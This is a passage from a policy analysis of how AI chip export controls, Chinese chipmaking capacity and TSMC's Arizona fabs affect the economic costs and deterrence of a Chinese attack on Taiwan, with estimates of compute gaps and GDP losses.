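| 80% | Stays level | 29.5 | 2.9 | 10 times |
| 95% | Grows 2.5-fold a year | 18.2 | 6.6 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | Stays level | 18.2 | 2.9 | 6 times |

Without a war, the United States would keep about five times as much compute as China if both countries' compute grew at the same rate. An attack on Taiwan would therefore narrow the gap substantially only if it cut off almost all new chips to the United States and Chinese production also grew quickly. Even if the United States received no new chips for two years, China would have to add more than 12 million H100-equivalents to catch up, about 14 times as many as Chinese designers had shipped in total.

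Huawei probably can't expand that fast, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory for AI chips as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. But Nvidia's chips get more compute from each gigabyte of memory, nearly three times as much as Huawei's in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Nvidia would have to lose about 99 per cent of its production for Huawei to match it in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concluded that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

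American chips sold to China before a war would stay there. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. That would also be more than all the compute ChinaTalk counted inside China. A Chinese company that had bought H200s could keep using them throughout a blockade, while one that rented them in Malaysia might lose access to them in a day.

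The figures are based on peak arithmetic speed, which can be misleading. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with export rules, has about 15 per cent of the H200's speed but is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. Huawei's chips may also perform below their specifications in practice, which would make China's position worse than the table suggests.

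War could change the comparison in ways these numbers leave out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that Chinese fabs would be less exposed than Taiwan's, since stopping them would probably take American strikes on the mainland. If each country disabled the other's fabs with cyberattacks, neither would make many chips, and the larger American stock of chips would matter more. The greater risk, according to the post, is a settlement in which Beijing bargains over surviving fabs and wins access to TSMC's chips or technology, which could give it much more compute than destroying the fabs would.

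### The cost to the world economy

Taiwan's chips go into phones, cars, medical equipment and factory machinery as well as AI systems, and a war would also disrupt shipping and trade unrelated to chips. Bloomberg Economics has made the most widely quoted estimates of the damage. The first, from January 2024, compared a war that drew in the United States with a blockade that cut Taiwan off from world trade.

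| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| World | 10.2% | 5% |

A 2026 version of the estimate raises the world's loss in a war from about $10 trillion to $10.6 trillion. In the 2024 version, China's loss as a share of GDP is about two and a half times America's, partly because China trades heavily with the countries that would impose sanctions on it.

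Bloomberg's war scenario assumes that the fighting stays in the region and that other governments impose sanctions on China. Many governments might refuse to impose them. China's loss would then be much smaller, but the damage from the chip shortage would remain.

Rhodium Group's "conservative" estimate for a blockade, more than $2 trillion, is lower partly because it leaves out sanctions and any military response. Up to $1.6 trillion of it is revenue companies would lose in a year without Taiwanese chips. Lost revenue overstates the loss to GDP because it counts some goods twice. If a carmaker stops production, the steel it would have bought is counted in both the steelmaker's lost sales and the carmaker's.

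The estimates may understate how much AI has raised the American stake since 2024. The four big American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 2 per cent of American GDP, much of it on data centres full of chips made in Taiwan. If the chips stopped arriving, much of that spending would stop. The direct effect on GDP would be smaller than 2 per cent, because imported hardware does not count as American output, but technology shares could fall sharply. American households own many of those shares and would probably spend less as their value fell.

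## Whether export controls make an attack more or less likely

American export controls already stop Chinese companies from buying some chips, so China would lose less if a war cut off Taiwan's supply. This weakens one of Beijing's reasons not to attack. The controls also slow China's AI development, which could make an attack more attractive if Chinese leaders come to fear a lasting American lead, or less attractive if that lead makes American forces harder to beat.

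### How the controls changed from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad set of chip export controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips, such as the H800, for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to cover those too. In a later press release, BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and its ability to make them.

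In December 2024, BIS expanded its export controls by claiming authority over more goods that foreign companies make with American technology, under its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

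The Biden administration added two more rules in January 2025, days before leaving office. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how foundries should check whose chips they were making, a few months after researchers found a TSMC-made part in one of Huawei's AI processors. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have set up licensing for AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the second rule.

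The Trump administration changed its policy on Nvidia's chips for China repeatedly in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales, but in July it agreed to let them resume. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, but by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

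In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

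Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more Chinese companies had licences but that deliveries were negligible. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had left the company the week before.

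Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent the use of them in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to serve these customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had once advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules.

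On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the customer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. BIS also asserted that an older rule had always covered data centres whose main remote user was Chinese, and invited companies to report their own violations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

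China can still import some chipmaking machines. The Dutch government bars ASML from selling China EUV machines and the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would extend these restrictions to most other DUV machines and stop ASML from servicing those already in China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

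| Way for China to get compute | American or allied rule in early December 2026 | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Buy AI chips | BIS reviews H200-class sales case by case and has never approved Blackwell | Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s |
| Rent chips abroad | Suppliers need a licence above the threshold | Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
| Have TSMC make Chinese designs | Foundries need a licence for AI chips from designers that BIS has not cleared | Beijing is considering restrictions of its own |
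| Make chips at home | No EUV machines or top DUV machines | Congress is deciding whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill |

### Thompson's case for selling chips

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks Washington restricts the wrong things. The controls have made China less dependent on TSMC, while the AI boom has made the United States more dependent on it. In 2020, when Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, he warned that the move would weaken TSMC's value as a deterrent.

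He argues that waiting has suited Beijing because China's military and industrial strength has been growing relative to America's. If the United States alone were about to have AI with decisive military value, waiting would become dangerous for Beijing. Stratechery argued in January that China's best strategy would then be "taking TSMC off of the board", which missiles could do.

In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025), Thompson proposes that Washington let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have their chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best chips. It would also close the loopholes in its equipment controls, so that SMIC could not become a good substitute for TSMC. Subsidies would help build American fabs. He expects that selling Nvidia's chips would keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software and so slow the growth of Huawei's alternative.

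He admits that the plan would "unleash" Chinese AI, though he thinks DeepSeek's success had already raised doubts about whether Washington could shut China out. He also admits that stricter equipment controls could push Chinese toolmakers to develop faster.

Under his plan, China would lose more by attacking, and the United States would be less likely to gain a decisive lead. The second effect is harder to win support for in Washington because it requires the United States to give up some of its lead.

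### Amodei's case for withholding them

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that selling H200s to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He called again for tighter controls in October.

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, by the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, sets out the reasoning behind this position. Amodei expected "super powerful AI" as early as 2026 or 2027, bringing large military advantages to whichever country had it, so the controls would need to work for only a few years. A Chinese lab might copy a leading American model, but China would still need huge numbers of chips to run it across its economy and armed forces. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has supported part of this argument by saying that his company's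 problem was chip bans, not money.

ICLE presents the dispute as one about timing. If transformative AI takes ten years or more, the controls may mostly encourage China to build its own chip industry. If it comes within two or three years, they could limit what China does with the technology.

That is a good guide to the effect on the AI race but a poorer guide to the risk of war. If powerful AI were a year away, destroying TSMC would come too late to stop it, so selling China chips would shrink the US lead and do little to prevent an attack. If powerful AI were 15 years away, China would have time to build a substitute for TSMC and might no longer depend on Taiwan's chips by then. Thompson's argument is strongest between these two timelines, when an attack could still slow American AI and China could not yet make enough chips of its own.

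Defenders of the controls also object that Beijing wants to end its dependence whatever Washington sells. Thompson partly concedes this. He expects Huawei to keep working with SMIC even if it can use TSMC, but with smaller orders and less urgency.

Selling chips has another weakness as a deterrent. After an attack, China would keep the chips it had bought and lose only future deliveries, whereas Chinese companies would lose access to rented chips within days. Orders at TSMC also create a continuing dependence, since China would need new deliveries every month. Renting Chinese companies chips in data centers abroad gives China more to lose than selling them chips, but BIS has just restricted renting.

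### What Huawei and SMIC can make

China had about a million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips in October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, and could rent almost another million abroad. The United States had more than 30 million. Aqib Zakaria, who gave these estimates, called everyone's numbers hazy, and the American figure is about double what ChinaTalk's earlier world total implies. Either way, China's own chips are a small fraction of American supply, and its factories have recently added only about 540,000 H100-equivalents a year.

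SMIC makes Huawei's latest AI chip, the Ascend 950, with DUV machines, which use light of a longer wavelength than EUV machines. SMIC therefore has to expose the finest layers several times, and each extra step can introduce defects. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders think only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, instead of the usual 80 per cent. If so, SMIC needs about twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

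China's chips may not improve much soon. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the newspaper that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Thompson predicted in February 2025 that SMIC would stall at roughly the 7-nanometre generation without a Chinese EUV machine, and so far he seems to be right.

A chipmaker that cannot make better chips can still increase output by building more production lines. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, studied the most capable kind of DUV machine, which prints through a layer of water. China imported about 90 of these a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them. At that rate, ChinaTalk reports, China could approach or match American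 AI chipmaking within a decade. Brown favours cutting off China's supply of these machines, which he thinks could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s.

That forecast assumes China can solve its other problems, including its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Brown's evidence does support one part of Thompson's plan, the tighter limits on equipment that both men want. A decade of unrestricted equipment imports could do more to end China's dependence than anything Huawei has achieved so far.

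A ban would probably also speed up the growth of Chinese toolmakers, which by Bernstein's estimate held less than 10 per cent of their home market in 2021 and now hold more than 25 per cent. If ASML could no longer service its machines in China, a Chinese lithography company might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them, according to a pseudonymous industry veteran quoted in the Hindustan Times.

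### What still comes from abroad

Legal imports are hard to measure because buyers of H200 chips need permission from Beijing as well as Washington. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. If they all got in, they would give China slightly more compute than the chips its own factories make in a year.

The count of 600,000 H200s does not fit well with Nvidia's accounts. If all of them had come from the $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter, they would have sold for $4,000 each, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of them came from other sales or the count is too high. Several big Chinese internet companies did obtain about 10,000 each in recent months.

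Smuggling is even harder to count. Central estimates range from about 450,000 to 660,000 H100-equivalents, and recent cases suggest that such numbers are possible but do not confirm them. American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server company Super Micro, with helping to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China, The Straits Times reports. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Investigators also suspect that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed diverted billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Mint's *Xi Jinping calls for free and open trade as China threatens retaliation*.

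Taiwanese authorities arrested suspected smugglers in May but could charge them only with document fraud, because sending AI chips to China without permission was not itself a crime. Taipei was considering making it one, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

Remote rental is the largest foreign source, at about a million H100-equivalents, and the new rule could shrink it quickly. Chinese companies could try to stay under the threshold by renting in blocks of 750, but replacing all of that capacity would take more than 1,300 separate data centres, and BIS adds together sites that share their work. The rule exempts chips that only run systems for recommending products or content, so a company like ByteDance may keep some of its capacity. Enforcement is uncertain, and BIS could still approve licences.

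### Beijing's own limits on foreign chips

China's government is also reducing the country's dependence on foreign chips. In November 2025 it ordered new state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove them or cancel their orders, according to a Reuters report carried by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. It is now planning a national network of data centres costing about $295 billion over five years, with at least 80 per cent Chinese technology, The Decoder reported in June.

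According to *China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (Tanna, 2026), the Financial Times revealed in July that the commerce ministry was consulting companies about a proposal to keep Chinese chip designs out of foreign foundries. The stated worry was that Western companies would acquire Chinese technology. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that Beijing is preparing for war, since Beijing would have a reason for the ban even if it expected peace.

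The proposal has moved forward in a different form. In October the ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it might restrict, including chip designs, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A company has to send its design abroad for a foreign foundry to make the chip, so the list could have much the same effect as the original proposal, depending on its details.

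Xataka's *China va a hacer todo lo posible por ganar la carrera* argues that a foundry ban would hurt Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, because SMIC is not ready for their orders. This argument is more convincing for Alibaba and ByteDance than for Huawei, which lost legal access to TSMC in 2020. The US rule of November also makes it harder for TSMC to accept such orders. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it removes two of the ways a foundry could show that a Chinese company's advanced chip was not a restricted AI chip. Even if Washington adopted Thompson's plan, Beijing might now refuse part of it.

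Chinese companies want foreign chips much more than their government does. They buy H200s when they can, rent chips in Malaysia and have allegedly smuggled others. This supports Thompson's view that they would choose TSMC if allowed. But the government would decide whether to go to war, and it seems willing to accept slower AI progress in return for less dependence on foreign chips.

### Whether the dependence is large and lasting enough

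The compute that China rents has too little commercial value to deter a war. If an H100 rents for about $2.50 an hour, a million of them running all year would cost about $22 billion, or 0.1 per cent of China's GDP. Bloomberg's economists estimate that a war over Taiwan would cost China 16.7 per cent of GDP in the first year. Even if the rented compute were worth ten times its price to the Chinese economy, losing it would add only about one percentage point to that loss.

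The controls have removed little of the economic cost of attacking Taiwan, because most of that cost comes from sanctions, lost trade and the ordinary chips that China still buys from Taiwan, which the controls mostly leave alone. But the stake in AI could grow. If Chinese companies could increase their rentals 2.5-fold a year at constant prices, after three years they would be spending about 1.7 per cent of today's GDP on them.

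Beijing would also have to expect the access to last. Suppose that losing foreign compute would cost China an amount D this year, and that Chinese leaders expect the dependence to shrink by a share s each year even if there is no war. The total they would lose by attacking now is

D + D(1 − s) + D(1 − s)² + … = D ÷ s

If China's leaders expect their dependence on Taiwan's chips to shrink by a tenth each year, the total loss from an attack would equal ten years of losses at today's level of dependence. If they expect it to halve each year, the total would equal only two years of such losses.

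China will probably need foreign chips into the 2030s, unless it solves its problems with lithography and memory sooner. It could lose access to them much earlier, because Washington keeps changing its policy. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A Chinese planner would have little reason to count on that.

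So far Beijing has treated the controls as a trade dispute. After the November rule, its commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" and asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The controls have been in place for four years without an attack, which is some evidence that they do not directly provoke one, but they could still be changing Beijing's long-term calculations.

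The greater danger, which Thompson describes, is that Chinese leaders come to expect AI to give the United States a decisive advantage and believe the controls will keep them from matching it. They do not seem to expect this now. If they did, they would value compute far above its market price, and access to it might become important enough to affect a decision about war. Washington would probably be least willing to sell chips then, because it would see the same military value in them. A policy of keeping China dependent would therefore have to start earlier, while both governments still think of AI mainly as an industry.

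Under the November rule, BIS will review rental licences case by case, so it could approve some that last several years. These would give Chinese companies access to chips that they could count on in peacetime but would lose in a war. They would also strengthen Chinese AI in the meantime, which is Amodei's objection. But the chips would stay outside China, where the United States and its partners could switch them off.

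## Whether moving factories to the United States weakens deterrence

Export controls affect how much China would lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped, and TSMC's new factories in Arizona affect how much the United States would lose. If Americans need Taiwan less, they may be less willing to fight for it, but China would also gain less by cutting off their chip supply. Which effect matters more depends partly on how soon the American plants can make AI chips in large numbers.

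### What the American plants make

On 4 December 2026 Donald Trump and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, broke ground on the company's fifth Arizona fab. Trump put TSMC's investment there at $365 billion, but the company said it was still $265 billion (The Straits Times, *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*). That money is for 12 fabs and packaging plants (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026).

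Only one of the 12 is making chips. It has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and the City of Phoenix describes its yields as comparable to Taiwan's. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* puts its output at up to 24,000 wafers a month, about 2.3 per cent of the advanced output projected for 2026.

Much of that output goes into phones and watches. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products this year, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each wafer yields 500 to 600 chips, Apple needs 14,000 to 17,000 wafers a month, which leaves less than half of the fab's capacity for other customers.

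The fab can make Nvidia's Blackwell, but The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that nearly every major family of AI chips is switching to 3 nanometres in 2026. Arizona will not make 3-nanometre chips in volume until the second half of 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gives the expected dates for machines to arrive in the next two fabs, and UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* reports that construction of a fourth has begun.

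Intel and Samsung also have advanced plants in the United States. Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona should be able to process about 40,000 wafers a month at full capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. TrendForce reported in 2025 that Samsung's new Texas fab will make Tesla's AI6 chip. Neither could quickly take over designs made for TSMC's process.

| Plant | Generation | Status or target | Source |
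|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 | GeekRadar |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm | Machines from late 2026; volume production in the second half of 2027 | Chen; GeekRadar |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2 nm and A16 (1.6 nm) | Machines from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade | Chen; GeekRadar |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 4 | 2 nm family | Under construction | UDN |
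| TSMC Arizona, fab 5 | Not announced | Ground broken in December 2026; no production date | GeekRadar |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A (Intel's 2 nm class) | About 40,000 wafers a month when full | Tom's Hardware |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm | For Tesla's AI6 chip | TrendForce |

More plants may follow. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Wei has sent teams to look at sites in Texas, and that Elon Musk wants his proposed Terafab to begin volume production there or elsewhere in the second half of 2028, though Musk admits the schedule is very uncertain.

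### Where Arizona's chips are packaged

AI chips made in Arizona still have to be packaged in Taiwan before anyone can use them. Tom's Hardware reported that in July 2026 Taiwan was still packaging every Blackwell die made in Arizona, and that the American plants that could take over the work would not start production before 2028. If China blockaded Taiwan in 2027, wafers made in Arizona would go unpackaged along with those made in Taiwan.

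Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production at its Arizona plant in early 2028. TSMC intends to have CoWoS and three-dimensional chip stacking in Arizona by 2029. TSMC has a financial reason to hurry because chips that return to the United States after packaging in Taiwan face a tariff of at least 15 per cent, according to UDN.

David Feith, a former technology official on the US National Security Council, says people often overlook this step. In June he said that rumours that America would stop needing Taiwan "within 18 months" were wrong (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He wants the move to include packaging, circuit boards and older chips as well as the newest fabs. Even then, American AI chips would need memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

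### How much of American demand the plants could meet

TSMC's expansion plans allow a rough estimate of the share of American AI chips that Arizona could make by 2028 and 2030. AI chips will mostly use 3-nanometre and newer processes by then. TSMC's target for 3 nanometres is about 165,000 wafers a month, and three new fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, could add 75,000 if each matched the capacity of Arizona's first fab. Tom's Hardware expects TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity to reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and to grow by 70 per cent a year through 2028, which would bring it to about 260,000. TSMC's total capacity for 3 and 2 nanometres would then be about 500,000 wafers a month.

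If Arizona's customers use the same share of their wafers for AI as customers elsewhere, and all the AI chips stay in the country, then

share of US demand = Arizona's share of capacity ÷ US share of AI chips

Epoch AI's figure for the US share is 72 per cent. The lower figure for 2028 includes only the 3-nanometre fab, and the higher one also includes half a fab at 2 nanometres. The figures for 2030 are based on the assumption that three or four fabs are running at these generations and that TSMC's total capacity grows by a fifth each year after 2028.

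| | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, wafers a month at 3 nm and newer | 25,000 to 37,500 | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| TSMC worldwide | 500,000 | 720,000 |
| Share of US AI-chip demand | 7 to 10% | 14 to 19% |

These shares cover fabrication only. Few of the chips might be packaged in the United States in 2028, so the share that could survive a blockade would be smaller. By 2030 the two shares could be close if TSMC's and Amkor's plants opened on time and were large enough. Washington could raise the Arizona share by giving AI chips priority over phone chips. But The Decoder reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis projects AI will take 86 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2027, which would leave little to reassign.

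Published forecasts are a little higher because they measure different things. In March 2025, TrendForce predicted that the United States would have 22 per cent of the world's advanced capacity by 2030 (Hunter, *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*). That forecast included Intel and Samsung and predated TSMC's latest expansion. CreditSights' *US Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency Strategy* estimates that Arizona's six original fabs could support 20 to 30 per cent of TSMC's leading-edge production, but not all six will be open by 2030. If AI companies were willing to use Intel and Samsung, American plants might meet about 30 per cent of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030.

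### The January agreement and the 50-50 proposal

In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed a 50-50 split, in which American plants would make half of the chips the United States needs. He argued that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan in a war if it had to get its chips from there. Taiwan's chief trade negotiator, Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun, replied that Taiwan would not agree to the split.

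Some Taiwanese commentators understood the proposal as a demand for half of Taiwan's production, which would be more than half of American demand because Taiwan also supplies the rest of the world. The share would also differ depending on whether it was measured in wafers, revenue or finished chips. The proposal was therefore more a negotiating position than a plan.

The January 2026 trade agreement set sums of money instead of a split. According to the Stimson Center, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide them with $250 billion in credit. The United States lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. Taiwanese companies can avoid separate tariffs on chips only by investing enough in American production.

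The credit helps companies borrow, so adding the two sums to get $500 billion would probably overstate how much they have promised to build. The U.S. Department of Commerce nevertheless calls the credit "additional Taiwan investment" and says it is for moving other parts of the supply chain to the United States.

The department credits the agreement for the extra $100 billion that TSMC promised Arizona in July. TSMC attributes the investment to customer demand, and Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the schedule "will depend on the market situation". TSMC has promised few dates, so it could slow down without breaking a promise if demand for AI chips fell.

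The Trump administration also wants American plants to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. In February, Taiwan's government called a larger demand, moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity to the United States, "impossible". Even the smaller goal looks unachievable for AI chips, since Arizona will probably make no more than about a tenth of them by then. It is more realistic for advanced chips as a whole, because Intel already makes many of its own processors in the United States.

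### Taiwan's rule on its newest technology

Taiwan's government requires chipmakers to keep their newest technology at home. Officials used to describe this as an "N-1" rule, which required plants abroad to stay at least one generation behind. By late 2025 they were describing an "N-2" rule, which requires a gap of two generations. A 2025 change to Taiwan's industrial law also strengthened the government's power to block investments abroad that would harm national security.

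How strict the N-2 rule is depends on what counts as a generation. Arizona now makes 4-nanometre chips, two generations behind the 2-nanometre chips made in Taiwan. Arizona should start making 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, when Taiwan's newest chips will still belong to the 2-nanometre family. That would satisfy the rule only if officials counted A16, part of that family, as a separate generation.

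TSMC also has a commercial reason to start each new generation in Taiwan. Wei explained in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that production engineers need to work closely with the company's researchers. Taiwan began making 3-nanometre chips in volume in late 2022, about five years before Arizona will. For 2-nanometre chips, Arizona could be three to five years behind.

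The limit has moved, though. In late 2025 TrendForce relayed a press report that TSMC would keep 1.4-nanometre production centred in Taiwan. This December TSMC included that generation, A14, among those it expects to make eventually in Phoenix, but gave no date. Taiwan should start volume production of A14 in 2028, so the rule could delay A14's move to Phoenix without stopping it.

### Taiwanese opinion and the main parties

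The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) supports TSMC's expansion. In March 2025 President Lai Ching-te called the Arizona project the "best model" for building supply chains that exclude Chinese companies, and denied that it resulted from American pressure, according to ABC News' *Taiwan's president hails Arizona chips project in meeting with visiting governor*. But his government rejected Lutnick's split and the 40 per cent goal, so it favours expansion abroad only while the newest production stays in Taiwan.

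The main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), is more suspicious. Former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the DPP in 2025 of handing over TSMC as a "protection fee", and Eric Chu, then the KMT's chairman, opposed the 50-50 proposal. Opposition politicians have summed up the charge as "Selling TSMC, selling Taiwan". They do not oppose trade with the United States but object to losing the industry, so the two parties differ mainly on whether the government can be trusted to stop the move from going too far.

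Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, rejects the claim that Washington is hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry. He told the Taipei forum where Feith spoke that the industry is doing better than ever. Most of TSMC's new plants are in Taiwan, which supports his view. But the United States could come to depend less on Taiwan's chips even as the industry grows, which is the worry about the shield.

The loss of Taiwanese trust in Washington that the Stimson Center describes could weaken deterrence before any fab moves.

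### Three predictions about deterrence

Simon Tang, a Taiwanese commentator, argued in the Taipei Times in October 2025 that moving factories to the United States would weaken the shield by making Taiwan less important to Americans. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities expects much the same effect but welcomes it, because new fabs would make it easier for the United States to stay out of a war.

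A small change in the American commitment could matter a good deal to Beijing. In the earlier illustration, China had a 10 per cent chance of winning if the United States fought and a 90 per cent chance if it did not. If the Arizona fabs lowered the chance of American intervention from 60 to 50 per cent, China's chance of winning would rise from 42 to 50 per cent.

It is unclear whether moving factories to the United States would weaken deterrence much. John Cheng, a retired businessman who has written in the Taipei Times, thinks the United States would fight to prevent the collapse of the regional order, not to save TSMC. If he is right, TSMC's Arizona factories make little difference to whether the United States would intervene, and Taiwan has been relying on a deterrent that was never very strong.

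New American fabs could instead make Taiwan safer by giving China less to gain from cutting off Taiwan's chips. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller make this case in general terms when they advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, though their argument is not about TSMC in particular. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's warning about the late 2020s also implies it, since they expect an attack to do less damage to American AI once more fabs have opened.

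Both predictions depend on the share of its chips that the United States would lose if it lost Taiwan's supply. As that share falls, the United States has less reason to fight for Taiwan, and China has less reason to attack America's chip supply. Moving fabs is therefore dangerous if Beijing mainly fears American forces, but helpful if it mainly fears American AI. The evidence suggests that politics and military odds matter more to Beijing than AI does, so the loss of American commitment is probably the larger risk in the long run, provided that chips affect whether Washington would fight.

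Others expect the factories to tie the United States and Taiwan together. Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos, a Honduran lawyer living in Taiwan, argues in Ketagalan Media that the plants give American companies, workers and politicians a stake in Taiwan's stability. He thinks Taiwan's leverage comes more from its engineers and newest processes than from the number of its fabs. He compares this to the United States starting to make the iPhone 15 while Taiwan makes the iPhone 17 and designs the 18. The Stimson Center also thinks closer ties could strengthen the shield, while Lyle Goldstein fears they could draw the United States into a war.

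Herrera Ramos supports his case with Japan's warning that a war over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and with a record American arms sale to Taiwan. Neither shows that the fabs caused the commitment, and Trump later held back about $14 billion of arms as leverage with Beijing. His argument is most convincing while the Arizona fabs cannot run well without Taiwan.

Herrera Ramos accepts that limit and expects the shield to hold for the rest of the decade, but warns that it could weaken if future American governments pushed to close the technology gap. TSMC's plan to bring A14 to Phoenix is a small step toward closing that gap.

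### The years of transition

A partly completed move of factories could give China a reason to attack early, before American fabs reduce the damage. The earlier calculation of lost compute roughly indicates how strong that reason is. Two years after an attack that removed 95 per cent of new American AI chips, the United States would be set back by about 1.7 years. If the attack removed 80 per cent, the setback would be 1.2 years. If Arizona and other plants outside Taiwan brought the loss down from 95 to 80 per cent by 2030, each year that Beijing waited would shorten the American setback by about six weeks.

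Six weeks is a small reward for starting a war a year sooner, especially if China's army is still improving. That time would matter more if Chinese leaders thought the AI race would be decided within a particular few years, but there is little sign that they think so.

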